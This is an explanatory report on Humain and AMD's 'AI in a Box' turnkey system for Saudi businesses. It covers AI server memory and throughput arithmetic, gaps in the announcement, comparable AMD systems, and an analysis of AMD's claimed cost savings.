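# AI in a Box: the turnkey AI system Humain and AMD launched in Saudi Arabia

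## Background: AI servers, turnkey systems and the two companies

AI in a Box is a turnkey computing system for companies in Saudi Arabia that are starting to use artificial intelligence (AI). "Turnkey" means the buyer gets hardware and software together, installed and ready to use. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and AMD, a US chipmaker, launched it on 31 August 2026. According to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026), it is meant to let businesses use AI without investing in hyperscale infrastructure, the very large data centres that the biggest cloud companies run.

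The processors in a machine like this, and how much memory they have, mostly determine what it can do. To judge whether it is worth buying, a buyer has to compare it with what else the same money would get.

### What an AI server contains

A language model, the kind of AI that answers questions and drafts documents, is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters. To produce text, a computer turns the user's request into numbers and combines them with the parameters through billions of multiplications. An AI server is a computer built to do this quickly for many people at once.

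According to AMD's launch-day press release (AMD, 2026), Humain already runs a much larger system in Saudi Arabia, whose main parts are AMD Instinct GPUs, AMD EPYC CPUs and networking equipment from the US company Cisco. A single server has the same kinds of parts, but fewer of them.

The GPUs (graphics processing units) do most of the arithmetic. Engineers first designed such chips to draw images, which also requires a huge number of simple calculations done at the same time. The CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor that handles the rest. It starts the operating system, receives requests, cuts text into pieces the model can handle and passes the work to the GPUs. Companies buy the two separately, sometimes from different makers. For instance, OpenAI chose EPYC processors as the host CPUs for its first custom AI chips, as Kovar reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue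 Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026).

Each GPU has its own fast memory, separate from the server's ordinary memory, and the model has to be stored there while it runs. If the model is too big for one GPU, software can split it across several, which must then exchange results constantly. Fast links carry that traffic inside the server, and networking equipment like Cisco's carries it between servers. This equipment matters a great deal in a data centre but much less to a company with one machine.

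The last part is software, which comes in layers. The lowest layer is the code that lets programs use the GPU; AMD's version is ROCm, and its rival Nvidia's is CUDA. The next layer is a program that loads the model and queues requests. The model comes above that, followed by the application that employees see, such as a chat window or a tool that searches contracts. A company without programmers has little use for a server with no application.

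### Training and inference

Training sets the model's parameters. The computer runs a passage through the model, measures how far the prediction was from the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a large model, it repeats this over trillions of words, on thousands of GPUs, for weeks or months.

Inference is the use of a trained model, with its parameters fixed, to answer requests. The model reads the request and produces its answer one token at a time. Suppliers measure and price AI use in tokens, which are units of text about three quarters of an English word long. Arabic often needs more tokens per word because many models split text according to patterns learned mainly from English.

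Few companies need to train a language model from scratch. They can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, on their own machines. To make it useful for their business, they can have software look up relevant company documents and add them to each request, which still involves only inference. They can also fine-tune the model by training it briefly on their own examples. Lighter fine-tuning methods train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged, so they need far less hardware than full training.

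### Whether a model fits

A simple rule gives the memory a model needs for inference:

*memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

("Weights" is another word for the parameters.) On top of this comes some working memory for each conversation.

ALLaM, Humain's Arabic language model, has a version with 34 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a common precision, the weights need 68 gigabytes (GB). Rounding every parameter to 4 bits reduces this to 17 GB, plus a little more for the scaling factors that 4-bit formats also store. Rounding also reduces accuracy, often only slightly, but a buyer who works in Arabic should test the effect in Arabic rather than rely on English test scores.

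The working memory holds intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so the model does not have to recalculate them for each new word. Its size depends on the model's design. If a model of this size has 48 layers (stages of calculation) and stores 2,048 2-byte numbers per layer for each token, the working memory takes up about 0.2 MB per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 English words, then takes up about 1.6 GB.

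On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, this model's weights leave 12 GB free at 16 bits, enough for seven such conversations at once. At 4 bits they leave 63 GB, enough for about forty. So a model can fit on a machine but serve too few people at once to be much use to an office of two hundred. A seller's statement that a system runs a model of a given size means little unless the seller also gives the precision and the number of simultaneous users.

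Memory also limits speed. To produce one token for one user, the GPU has to read essentially all the weights of a model like this. If it reads 4,000 GB a second, it can read 68 GB of weights at most 59 times a second, which limits the answer to 59 tokens a second. With 4-bit weights, the limit is about 235. Serving several users together raises total output, because one pass over the weights can produce a token for each of them. Splitting the model between servers has a more limited benefit because the connections between them are much slower than memory. Each 800-gigabit connection in Humain's data-centre system carries 100 GB a second, a fortieth of the reading speed in this example.

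Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster. Memory must still hold all the parameters, because the next token may require different ones.

Full training needs far more memory than inference. The usual methods take roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer must also store the corrections to the parameters and a running record of earlier corrections. A model with 34 billion parameters therefore needs 544 GB, not counting the memory for the training text being processed. A machine that can easily run a model may not have enough memory to train it.

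### Three ways to get AI computing

A company can pay a provider for each token, rent GPUs in the provider's data centre, or own a machine. The second option is called GPU-as-a-service, and Humain sells it.

| | Pay per token | Rent GPUs | Own a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill depends on | Amount of text processed | Time reserved, busy or idle | Purchase price, power, space and staff |
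| Who runs the model | The provider | The customer, on the provider's hardware | The customer, or a contractor |
| Which models | Whatever the provider sells, including closed ones | Mostly open-weight models, or the customer's own | Mostly open-weight models, or the customer's own |
| Where the data go | The provider's data centre | The provider's data centre | Usually nowhere: the machine is on the customer's site |

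Paying per token is the natural way to begin because it needs no capital and a failed experiment costs almost nothing. It is also how most companies use the strongest closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters. But the bill grows with use, and company data goes to someone else's computers.

An owned machine costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle, so whether it is cheaper than a service that charges per token depends on how much it is used. The break-even volume, in millions of tokens a year, is the machine's full yearly cost divided by the service's price per million tokens. As an illustration in round figures, if a machine costs $100,000 a year, including a share of the purchase price, electricity and staff, and a service charges $1 per million tokens, owning breaks even at 100 billion tokens a year. For 500 employees working 250 days a year, that is 800,000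 tokens per person per day, more than anyone types or reads. Software that works through whole archives, or AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, might reach that volume, but the machine would then have to process about 3,200 tokens per second, day and night, which a small one may not manage.

On these figures, a company just starting with AI would have trouble justifying a machine on cost alone. The better reasons to buy one are usually control over data, a predictable bill, or a site with a poor connection, such as a remote oil facility. Token prices would have to rise a lot, or the machine become much cheaper, for such a company to break even.

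Owning an AI server also takes skills that beginners seldom have. Someone has to choose GPUs with enough memory, install compatible software versions, load a model, connect it to company data, and repair the server when it fails. With a turnkey system, the seller chooses the components, installs the software and tests the system before delivery. The customer still has to supply power and cooling, decide who may see which documents, and find a task worth automating. Whether the seller also handles updates and repairs depends on the contract.

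A system can be called "turnkey" without including everything the buyer needs. Kovar applies the word to systems based on Helion, an AMD rack design that in one version holds up to 144 CPUs and no GPUs. Such a rack may well arrive ready to switch on, but an office that wants a chat assistant would still have to do nearly all the work of setting one up. Buyers of any turnkey system need to find out how many of the software layers come with it, and above all whether they include a model and a working application.

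### Humain and AMD

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain on 12 May 2025 as a company owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and became its chairman. Its chief executive is Tareq Amin. The entry *HumAIn* (2026) in the OECD's database of AI policies calls it Saudi Arabia's "national AI company". PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) lists its tasks as buying hardware, bringing various data-centre projects together and speeding up the adoption of AI, with energy, healthcare, manufacturing and financial services among its target sectors. Humain has four lines of business: data centres; computing infrastructure and cloud services; AI models, including ALLaM; and applications for particular industries. In principle, it can supply every layer of a turnkey system except the chips. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn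 deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported on 1 November 2026 that the oil company Saudi Aramco had completed its purchase of 49%, which leaves PIF with 51%. According to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), Aramco is also contributing AI and computing assets and plans to use Humain's services in its own industrial operations. AI in a Box is meant for oil and gas, among other industries, so Aramco is an obvious candidate to buy it, but because Aramco part-owns Humain, its order would be weak evidence of demand among ordinary Saudi companies.

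AMD, based in California and led by Lisa Su, is a distant second to Nvidia in AI chips but a much stronger competitor in ordinary server processors. Its data-centre revenue rose 97% in a year to $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026). Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for its quarter to 25 October, more than twelve times as much and up 110%, so AMD fell further behind despite its growth. AMD's figure includes EPYC CPUs as well as Instinct GPUs, and Nvidia's includes networking equipment. AMD's share of server CPUs, where its main rival is Intel, had reached 35.5% by November 2026, according to *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026). The dozens of first-time business customers that Su told analysts about, in fields such as finance and healthcare, were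 also buyers of EPYC servers. The GPU customers she named were Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, which now run their work on AMD's newest Instinct systems. That is good evidence that the chips and ROCm, which reached version 10 in the same quarter, can handle demanding models. But these firms employ engineers who can adapt software to an unfamiliar GPU, and a Saudi manufacturer buying its first AI server probably does not. Developers have long written AI software for Nvidia's CUDA first, and although the most widely used programs for running models now work on ROCm too, newer or more specialised ones may need changes. In a turnkey system, the seller should do that work, at least for the software that comes with the machine.

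## What was announced on 31 August 2026, and what was not

Humain and AMD announced AI in a Box in Riyadh on 31 August 2026 without disclosing which software comes with it or most of the other details a buyer would need. Middle East AI News identified that date as the first day of the LEAP technology fair. CairoScene's *KSA’s HUMAIN Unveils ‘AI in a Box’ and AI-Native OS* (2026) and MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches AI in a Box and Targets HUMAIN OS Commercial Release* give 30 August instead, but they are so alike that they probably share a source, and 31 August is the better-supported date.

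### What the companies announced

Humain builds the system with AMD Instinct GPUs and AMD EPYC CPUs. Developing Telecoms' *New AI solution targets Saudi enterprise users*, which stays close to the companies' press release, describes it as a turnkey system for "entry-level use cases" in industries including oil and gas, financial services and manufacturing. Customers can use it to start deploying AI, try new uses and give more employees access to AI tools. The companies have announced it only for businesses in Saudi Arabia.

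Neither company explained what counts as entry-level. The uses they listed are mostly inference, so the system could be fairly small and still do what they promise. But the customers may be large, since banks and oil companies can employ thousands of people and still be new to AI. A system that suits one department of a bank may be far too expensive for a family-owned factory.

### The argument for starting small

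Arab News quoted Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, summing up the product's purpose: "Start with a workload. Prove the value. Scale from there." A workload is a job for the computer, such as answering staff questions about company rules. Amin argues that companies should not have to commit to very large systems before they know what AI can do for them.

An invented example shows why this can be good advice. Suppose a full deployment costs $10 million and would be worth $20 million if it worked, but has only a 30% chance of working. A company that buys it at once loses $4 million on average. If a $500,000 trial can first show whether the deployment will work, the company buys it only when it will, and gains $2.5 million on average. The trial would be worth buying at any price up to $3 million.

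However, the trial has to be a good guide to the full deployment. A small machine might run only a weaker model and fail at a job that a stronger model could do. A trial could also be too encouraging if twenty enthusiasts get good results from a tool that two thousand busy colleagues later ignore.

The trial also has to cost less than other ways of learning the same thing. A test on a service that charges per token might cost only a few thousand dollars. So Amin's reasoning is a good argument for small trials in general, but it applies to AI in a Box mainly for companies that cannot use such a service, for example because their data must stay on their premises.

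Amin also wants to make it much simpler for a company to go from a first use to company-wide deployment. This is plausible, because Humain already runs a data-centre system with the same two families of AMD processors. Customers could probably move software they develop on AI in a Box to that system without adapting it to another maker's GPUs. But neither company has described how customers would do this or what it would cost.

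Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, argued that AI can have its full effect only if advanced computing is available to "businesses of every size". AI can raise a country's output only to the extent that its companies use it, and most companies cannot hire a team to choose, assemble and maintain AI servers. If that work costs $200,000, an oil company can easily afford it, but a small manufacturer may decide against using AI. A seller that does the work once and sells the same system many times can spread the cost over all its customers.

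Whether AI in a Box does this depends on its price, which the companies have not announced. Small businesses can also pay per token, and for many of them the harder part is working out what to use AI for. AMD acknowledged this in an article after the fair, writing that many business leaders are still deciding where to start and how to show a return. Besides a server, they may need help from people who know both AI and their industry, but AMD did not say whether the product includes any.

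### What the companies left out

tbreak, a technology site, was unusual in pointing out what was missing. It reported that the companies had given no price, hardware configuration or delivery date, had published no technical specifications, and had not named any business that would receive the system.

AMD's later article fills none of these gaps. It mainly adds a second name, the "HUMAIN AI Application Platform". By early December 2026, neither company appears to have published a specification or product page, or announced an order or installation. The table lists what they had made public by then.

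| Detail | What is public | What a buyer cannot judge without more |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | AMD Instinct, but no model or number | Which AI models fit, and how many people can use them at once |
| Software | Humain's "full-stack" capabilities, but no list | How much the customer would still have to build |
| Price | Nothing | Whether renting or paying per token would be cheaper |
| Delivery | No date | When a project could start |
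| Sales and support | Humain builds the system, but no seller or service terms | Whom to order from, and who repairs it |
| Location | Nothing explicit | Who provides power and cooling, and where the data go |
| Customers | Three target industries, but no names | Whether the system works well for anyone yet |

The number of GPUs alone could change the system's capacity about tenfold. Humain's data-centre system uses AMD's MI355X, a GPU with 288 GB of memory. If AI in a Box had one MI355X, the 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM would take up 68 GB at 16 bits, leaving 220 GB free. With the working memory assumed earlier, that is enough for about 140 simultaneous conversations of 8,000 tokens each. Eight of these GPUs could hold about 1,400, although the system might become too slow before it ran out of memory. There is no evidence that AI in a Box uses the MI355X, and an Instinct GPU with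 less memory would give lower figures.

The lack of a named customer is weak evidence about sales. Three months is a short time for a large company to choose, order and install a server, and many companies do not publicise what they buy. Still, Humain likes to announce its customers. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that during the fair Humain named Adobe as the first global software company to move AI work onto its computing infrastructure. If a well-known Saudi bank had installed AI in a Box and been happy with it, Humain would have had good reason to announce that too.

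At least eight outlets covered the launch, but nearly everything they reported about the product comes from the press release. *HUMAIN, AMD unveil ‘AI in a Box’ in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) repeated the uses, industries and processors named in the release and paraphrased both chief executives. TelecomTV quoted one sentence of the release in a round-up of Humain's week. Arab News added background on Humain's other deals, such as its investment in the Saudi AI company MOZN, but no further details of the system, and illustrated its report with a stock photograph. None of the eight reported trying the system or speaking to a customer. For information about the product, the coverage therefore amounts to a single source, the companies selling it.

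### At the customer's site or in a data centre

The companies also did not make clear where the hardware would be. A customer might receive a server to install in its own building, or it might use GPUs in a Humain data centre, packaged with software and support.

The first reading is more likely. Humain already rents out GPUs in its data centre, so a hosted version of AI in a Box would partly duplicate that service. AMD's article also describes AI as spreading from large data centres into companies' own systems. The product's name is weak evidence, but "Box" suggests a physical machine, and in February 2026 Understand Tech's *Production-ready, fully managed AI for regulated, air-gapped, and mission-critical environments* (2026) announced a different product called "AI-In-a-Box" that runs entirely on the customer's premises.

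But much of the wording fits a hosted service just as well. The companies promise access to computing, and a business that rents GPUs from Humain also avoids building hyperscale infrastructure. "Turnkey" could describe a hosted service too, because a provider can install everything in its own building and give the customer a login. Humain might offer both versions.

AMD also calls the product an application platform, which suggests that software is a large part of it. An application platform is usually software on which a company builds and runs its own applications. It may include finished applications, such as a chat assistant, or only the tools to make them.

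The term "full-stack" doesn't specify the software either, because Humain counts everything from data centres to applications as part of the stack. The software could be anything from a copy of ALLaM with a ready-made chat window to an account on Humain's cloud. One possibility is Humain One, which AI Magazine's *HUMAIN’S BOLD LEAP INTO AGENTIC AI* (2026) describes as an interface to more than 150 AI agents that handle corporate tasks from payroll to project management. Neither company has announced that AI in a Box includes it.

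If most of the value is in the software, a buyer can learn more from a demonstration than from a list of processors. The demonstration should use the buyer's own documents, in Arabic if its staff work in Arabic. The buyer should also ask what happens when the software licence ends. The server will keep some of its value if it can run other companies' software, but it may become useless if it works only with Humain's.

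The location of the hardware matters a great deal for Amin's advice to start small and scale up. A customer that buys a server outright for its own site still owns it if the trial fails, and the server loses value as newer GPUs come out. If the trial succeeds, the customer has to buy more servers or move the work to a data centre. Moving would send its data off site, which it may have bought the server to avoid.

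A customer may not fully control its data even with the server on site, because Humain's engineers might connect remotely to install updates or fix faults. The contract should specify what the engineers can see, whether they can copy anything, and whether the customer can cut the connection and still use the system.

A hosted version would fit Amin's advice better. The customer could stop paying when the contract ended, or rent more capacity without finding room for another server. But the customer would have to trust Humain with its data and rely on the connection to Humain's data centre. It should compare the price with other companies' GPU rental prices, because it would be buying much the same service with more software.

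### Humain's other launches that week

Humain gave buyers much more information about the Horizon Ultra, a laptop it unveiled on the same day, than about AI in a Box. According to Qualcomm (2026), which helped Humain develop the laptop and makes its Snapdragon X2 Elite processor, companies could buy it from 20 September through a sales partner, AlFalak. It can run some AI models without an internet connection. The first version runs Windows, and Humain plans to introduce its own operating system, HUMAIN OS, on the next version in 2027.

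Humain is developing HUMAIN OS with KORA Systems, which specialises in operating systems. HUMAIN OS is based on Linux, a free operating system. The user describes a goal, and the system chooses a suitable AI model and decides whether to run it on the laptop, on the company's own computers or in the cloud. LEAP's *HUMAIN OS*, from the fair's programme, advertised a launch. However, Humain showed only an early version that was not yet for sale, according to its announcement in Pipeline's *HUMAIN and KORA Forge AI-Native OS Partnership*.

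Humain aims to run a 26-billion-parameter model on the laptop's AI processor. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 13 GB. If the model runs at a useful speed, some employees could use a laptop for work that would otherwise need a shared server. A shared server would still be better for larger models and for searching documents that many people use. AI in a Box could be that server, and HUMAIN OS could send it jobs that are too big for a laptop, but neither Humain nor AMD has announced plans to connect the two.

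## Two AMD systems with published specifications

Two other AMD-based products from 2026 give an idea of what a packaged system can do. One is AMD Instinct Coder, a server for companies that write software, and the other is a range of Dell servers that take AMD's MI350P card. Their makers have published most of the technical details that Humain and AMD left out for AI in a Box. There is no evidence that Humain uses either design, and its machine could be much smaller, but any system with Instinct GPUs has the same limits on memory, speed and cost.

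### AMD Instinct Coder

On 5 August, AMD (2026) announced Instinct Coder with Supermicro, which makes the server, and Spectro Cloud, which supplies the software. The turnkey system helps programmers write, test and update code on a machine their employer owns.

According to StorageReview's *AMD Instinct Coder Puts 8 MI325X GPUs Behind Local AI Coding*, the server has eight MI325X GPUs, two 64-core EPYC CPUs and 3 TB of ordinary memory. Each GPU has 256 GB of its own memory, which it can read at up to 6,000 GB a second. The MI325X is a generation older than the MI355X in Humain's data-centre system.

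Programmers keep the tools they already use, such as Claude Code or Cursor, but the tools send their requests to the customer's machine. There, a program called a router checks each request against rules the customer has set, such as how sensitive the code is, how hard the task is and how much the team has already used. It sends most requests to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that runs on the eight GPUs. It can pass the rest to closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but it blocks all outside traffic until the customer allows it, according to Spectro Cloud.

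Instinct Coder therefore includes every software layer a beginner needs: a model, a program to run it, and a connection to a working application. Spectro Cloud supports the software, and Supermicro promises on-site hardware repairs by the next business day for three years. It is unclear whether that promise applies in Riyadh. StorageReview reported in August that the partners had not yet approved the final configurations, prices and regional support. Spectro Cloud now says in *Game over for token costs* that the machine ships within two weeks.

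AMD also lists a newer version, Instinct Coder 355, which has eight MI355X GPUs and supports up to 85 developers. The original supports up to 50, of whom 30 can work at the same time.

### Dell servers with the MI350P

The MI350P is for companies that want to add AI to their existing server rooms. It plugs into a standard expansion slot, like a desktop computer's graphics card. AMD's other recent Instinct GPUs are modules that need a purpose-built chassis with enough power and airflow for eight of them. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI350P* explains that AMD made the card by halving the MI350X, a close relative of the MI355X. The card has 144 GB of memory, which it can read at up to 4,000 GB a second.

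Dell said that two of its air-cooled servers, the PowerEdge XE7745 and R7725, would support the card from July 2026, and that customers would not need to redesign their data centres. Customers can start with a few cards and add more later. The table compares Instinct Coder with a server holding eight MI350P cards, the most that StorageReview describes in one machine.

| | Instinct Coder | Server with eight MI350P cards |
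|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 2,048 GB | 1,152 GB |
| Combined reading speed | 48,000 GB a second | 32,000 GB a second |
| Power for the GPUs alone | About 8 kW | 4.8 kW, or 3.6 kW in a slower mode |
| Connection between GPUs | Fast direct links | The server's ordinary slots, at 128 GB a second |
| Installation | Purpose-built server | Standard air-cooled server |
| Software | Model, router and usage records | AMD's tools for running and adapting models |

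Spectro Cloud estimates in its online calculator, *See how much AMD Instinct™ Coder can save you*, that an eight-GPU server uses about 80,000 kilowatt-hours a year when it is busy 85% of the time. That is an average of 9 kW, roughly as much as four or five electric heaters running constantly. Cooling and other overheads raise the total to 14 kW. A standard Saudi wall socket supplies about 3 kW, so the server needs its own electrical supply and a properly cooled room. Two MI350P cards use only 1.2 kW, plus whatever the rest of their server needs, and many existing server rooms could handle that load.

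The slower connection between MI350P cards matters only when a model is too big for one card. StorageReview considers it workable for inference but recommends the larger modules for demanding training.

The Dell servers are a less complete package. Dell's announcement covers the software for running models but mentions no chat assistant or other finished application.

### Which models fit

The table applies the memory rule to ALLaM, GLM-5.2 and two of the largest open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3, to show how much memory each leaves for users' conversations. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a test of AI chips for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the sizes of the last three models.

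| Model | Parameters | Precision | Weights | Free on eight MI325X | Free on eight MI350P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 34B | 34 billion | 16 bits | 68 GB | 1,980 GB | 1,084 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 8 bits | 744 GB | 1,304 GB | 408 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 8 bits | 1,600 GB | 448 GB | Does not fit |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 4 bits | 800 GB | 1,248 GB | 352 GB |
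| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 648 GB | Does not fit |

Real models often need somewhat more than this. Georgiou (2026), in *Architecture-Aware LLM Inference Optimization on AMD Instinct GPUs*, loaded four models onto a server with eight MI325X GPUs and recorded the memory they took. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters at 8 bits, needed about 710 GB, only 4% more than the rule predicts. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters at 4 bits, needed about 620 GB instead of 500 GB, probably because some of its parts stay at higher precision. (Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took over 960 GB at what should have been 8 bits. That is more than it would need at 16 bits, so something in the set-up or the measurement was probably wrong.)

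If Kimi K3 also needs 25% more memory than the rule predicts, it would take up 1,750 GB and still fit on the Instinct Coder hardware, with about 300 GB to spare. DeepSeek V4 Pro would take up 1,000 GB at 4 bits, leaving only about 150 GB free on the eight MI350P cards.

ALLaM is far easier to run. A single MI350P has 76 GB left after loading the model at 16 bits, enough for 47 conversations of 8,000 tokens at the 1.6 GB each assumed earlier. One MI325X has room for about 117. Since few employees send a request at the same moment, one card might have enough memory for an office of several hundred people. AMD also lets customers divide an MI350P into four parts with 36 GB each. ALLaM needs 17 GB at 4 bits, so each part could hold a separate copy, perhaps one for each department. If AI in a Box is meant mainly for ALLaM and entry-level tasks, it needs far less hardware than Instinct Coder has.

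Coding agents need much more working memory because they reread large amounts of code. The median request contained 88,000 tokens in the agent sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If GLM-5.2 uses 0.1 MB of working memory per token, a reasonable assumption for models that compress this memory, a request of that size takes 8.8 GB. Eight MI325X GPUs then have room for about 148 such requests and eight MI350P cards for 46, but in practice the GPUs become too slow long before they reach those numbers.

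### Measured speed

Georgiou's server, running DeepSeek V3.2, produced 1,239 output tokens a second when it handled 500 requests at once, or 15,343 a second including the tokens it read. At that load, each user would get only two or three output tokens a second, compared with about 19 when the server handled 25 requests at once. The test used short, repetitive prompts, and the software may have saved some work by reusing earlier results.

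SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 — MI325X vs MI355X* gives figures for earlier versions of GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, with about 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write per request. Eight MI325X GPUs could serve about 34 users at 14 tokens a second each, or about 8 users at 24 tokens a second. These figures fit well with Georgiou's result and make AMD's limit of 30 simultaneous developers believable if they accept a slow machine. Fourteen tokens a second is about ten English words a second, faster than most people read, but an agent that writes 10,000 tokens of code at that speed takes 12 minutes.

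Agents with long sessions are harder to serve. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B — MI325X vs MI355X Performance per Dollar* replays real coding sessions. At 37 tokens a second, the MI325X handled about two sessions and the MI355X about 15. The MI325X result is weak evidence because it seems to rest on very few runs. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.2 on MI325X* lists seven configurations, all from 8 August. The hosting company Featherless AI got better results on its MI325X hardware. Its *From expensive closed-source AI factories to efficient open-source factories* reports that 8 to 12 agents at once gave the best balance between each agent's speed and total output.

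So the original Instinct Coder can probably serve 30 people who ask occasional questions, but not 30 who keep agents running all day. The newer version should do much better, because SemiAnalysis measured 4.2 times as much output per GPU on the MI355X at 14 tokens a second per user, while AMD raised its developer limit only from 50 to 85.

The closest comparison for ALLaM is Llama 2 70B, an older model with about twice as many parameters. StorageReview reported that AMD's MI355X system reached 100,282 tokens a second running Llama 2 70B in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. That was 3.1 times the MI325X result, so the MI325X system must have reached about 32,000. Even a tenth of the MI325X rate would give 160 people 20 tokens a second each. The MI350P should be slower than either, but StorageReview had not yet tested one when it described the card.

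### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The open-weight models that run on a customer's own machine are some months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. By that measure, the leading open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, used an index that combines many tests and put the average gap at four months for January to May 2026.

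The gap is larger for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a visual reasoning test on furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the questions can end up in the training data, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model will perform on a company's own documents.

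A delay of a few months matters little for routine work. A bank that wants summaries of its own policies, for example, does not need the best model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the difference shows mainly on tasks that would take a person more than about eight hours.

But these gaps are for the best open-weight models, which may not fit on the machine a company has bought. A model the size of ALLaM is probably much further behind on difficult reasoning, though it might still be the better choice for Arabic.

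### The claim of 70% lower costs

AMD (2026) said in its launch post that Instinct Coder can cost up to 70% less than using the best closed models over the internet and can pay for itself in as little as six months. According to a footnote, these figures come from Spectro Cloud and AMD has not verified them. The figures are for a hypothetical company with 50 developers, according to Spectro Cloud's *Enterprise AI coding, on infrastructure you own*. Neither launch text includes how much those developers spend.

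AMD does give this information for Instinct Coder 355, which it claims cuts costs by about 75%. It assumes a customer with 85 developers who each spend $2,000 a month on outside AI services, or $2.04 million a year in total. After buying the machine, the customer still spends 10% of that amount on closed models. AMD puts the customer's new yearly cost at $513,500.

The costs in AMD's footnote add up to only about $451,000 a year. AMD gives a server price of $590,000 including software, spread over three years, plus $50,000 a year in running costs and $204,000 for closed models. Spectro Cloud's calculator appears to explain the difference. It lists the Dell server at $628,500, including a 15% reseller margin, and a software subscription at $50,000 a year, which brings the yearly cost to exactly $513,500. The discrepancy barely changes the saving, but a buyer who took the footnote literally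 would budget too little.

The same assumptions reproduce the original claim. Spectro Cloud prices the MI325X server at $450,000, or $150,000 a year over three years. Running costs and software each add $50,000 a year, bringing the annual total to $250,000. If 50 developers spend $2,000 a month each and 10% of that spending remains, the saving is 69% and the machine pays for itself in just under six months. Spectro Cloud probably arrived at its figures this way, but it has not confirmed this.

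Spending $2,000 a month per developer is unusually high. Spectro Cloud puts ordinary use at $150 to $250 and heavy use of agents at $500 to $2,000. It also says that 20–35% of requests need a closed model, and these are presumably the hardest and most expensive. The table shows how the saving changes if 50 developers spend less, or if a quarter of the spending still goes to closed models.

| Spending per developer a month | Yearly bill without the machine | Result if 10% of spending remains | Result if 25% remains |
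|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $120,000 | Costs 118% more | Costs 133% more |
| $550 | $330,000 | Saves 14% | Costs 1% more |
| $1,000 | $600,000 | Saves 48% | Saves 33% |
| $2,000 | $1,200,000 | Saves 69% | Saves 54% |

The $550 row corresponds to "typical use" in Spectro Cloud's calculator. If more than 30% of the spending remains, a buyer cannot save 70%, even if the machine is free.

Spectro Cloud also compares the machine only with the most expensive alternative. A company willing to use GLM-5.2 for most of its work can pay a hosting service to run it. The hosted price is $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, according to llm-d, an open-source project for running models on many servers. Much of the claimed saving comes from switching to a cheaper model, which a company can do without buying a server.

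### A break-even example

To compare a machine with a hosted service, a buyer can calculate what each token costs:

*cost per token = (purchase price ÷ years of use + yearly power and staff) ÷ tokens served a year*

The example below assumes that a company uses its machine for three years and cannot resell it. The prices come from Spectro Cloud and include $50,000 a year for power, space and staff, and another $50,000 for software. The example treats the throughput SemiAnalysis measured at 14 tokens a second per user as full use. At that level, eight MI325X GPUs process about 3,900 tokens a second, or 124 billion a year, and eight MI355X GPUs process about 515 billion a year. These totals count eight tokens read for every one written. At that ratio, the hosted price of GLM-5.2 averages $1.73 per million tokens.

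| Share of full use | MI325X machine, $250,000 a year | MI355X machine, $309,500 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20.18 per million tokens | $6.01 |
| 40% | $5.05 | $1.50 |
| 80% | $2.52 | $0.75 |

Even if the MI325X machine ran at full speed day and night, its tokens would cost $2.02 per million, which is still above $1.73. The MI355X machine breaks even at about 35% use.

Staff in an office open 2,000 hours a year would use only 23% of the machine's yearly capacity, even if they kept it fully busy whenever they were at work. To reach 35%, the company would also need jobs that run overnight.

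Owning a machine looks better when the alternative is paying for a closed model. If that model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, or $7.22 on average, the MI325X machine breaks even at 28% use and the MI355X machine at about 8%. This comparison is fair only for tasks that GLM-5.2 does as well as the closed model.

Electricity hardly affects any of these results. Spectro Cloud estimates that power and cooling cost $11,000 a year at US prices, less than 5% of the yearly total. Staffing could matter more, because Spectro Cloud allows only $39,000 a year for staff, rack space and networking combined, which would not pay for one full-time engineer in many countries.

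The example understates how much work the machine can do for coding agents, which reread the same text many times, because a server can keep its earlier results in memory instead of repeating the work. Hosted services usually charge less for reread text too, so it is hard to know which option benefits more. llm-d found that self-hosting GLM-5.2 for agents on 64 rented Nvidia GPUs cost $0.05 to $0.08 per million tokens read, against $1.40 for the hosted service. The self-hosting figure covers only GPU rental, and the GPUs were under constant heavy load. This suggests that self-hosting can be very cheap for a company with enough work to fill 64 GPUs, but few companies new to AI have that much.

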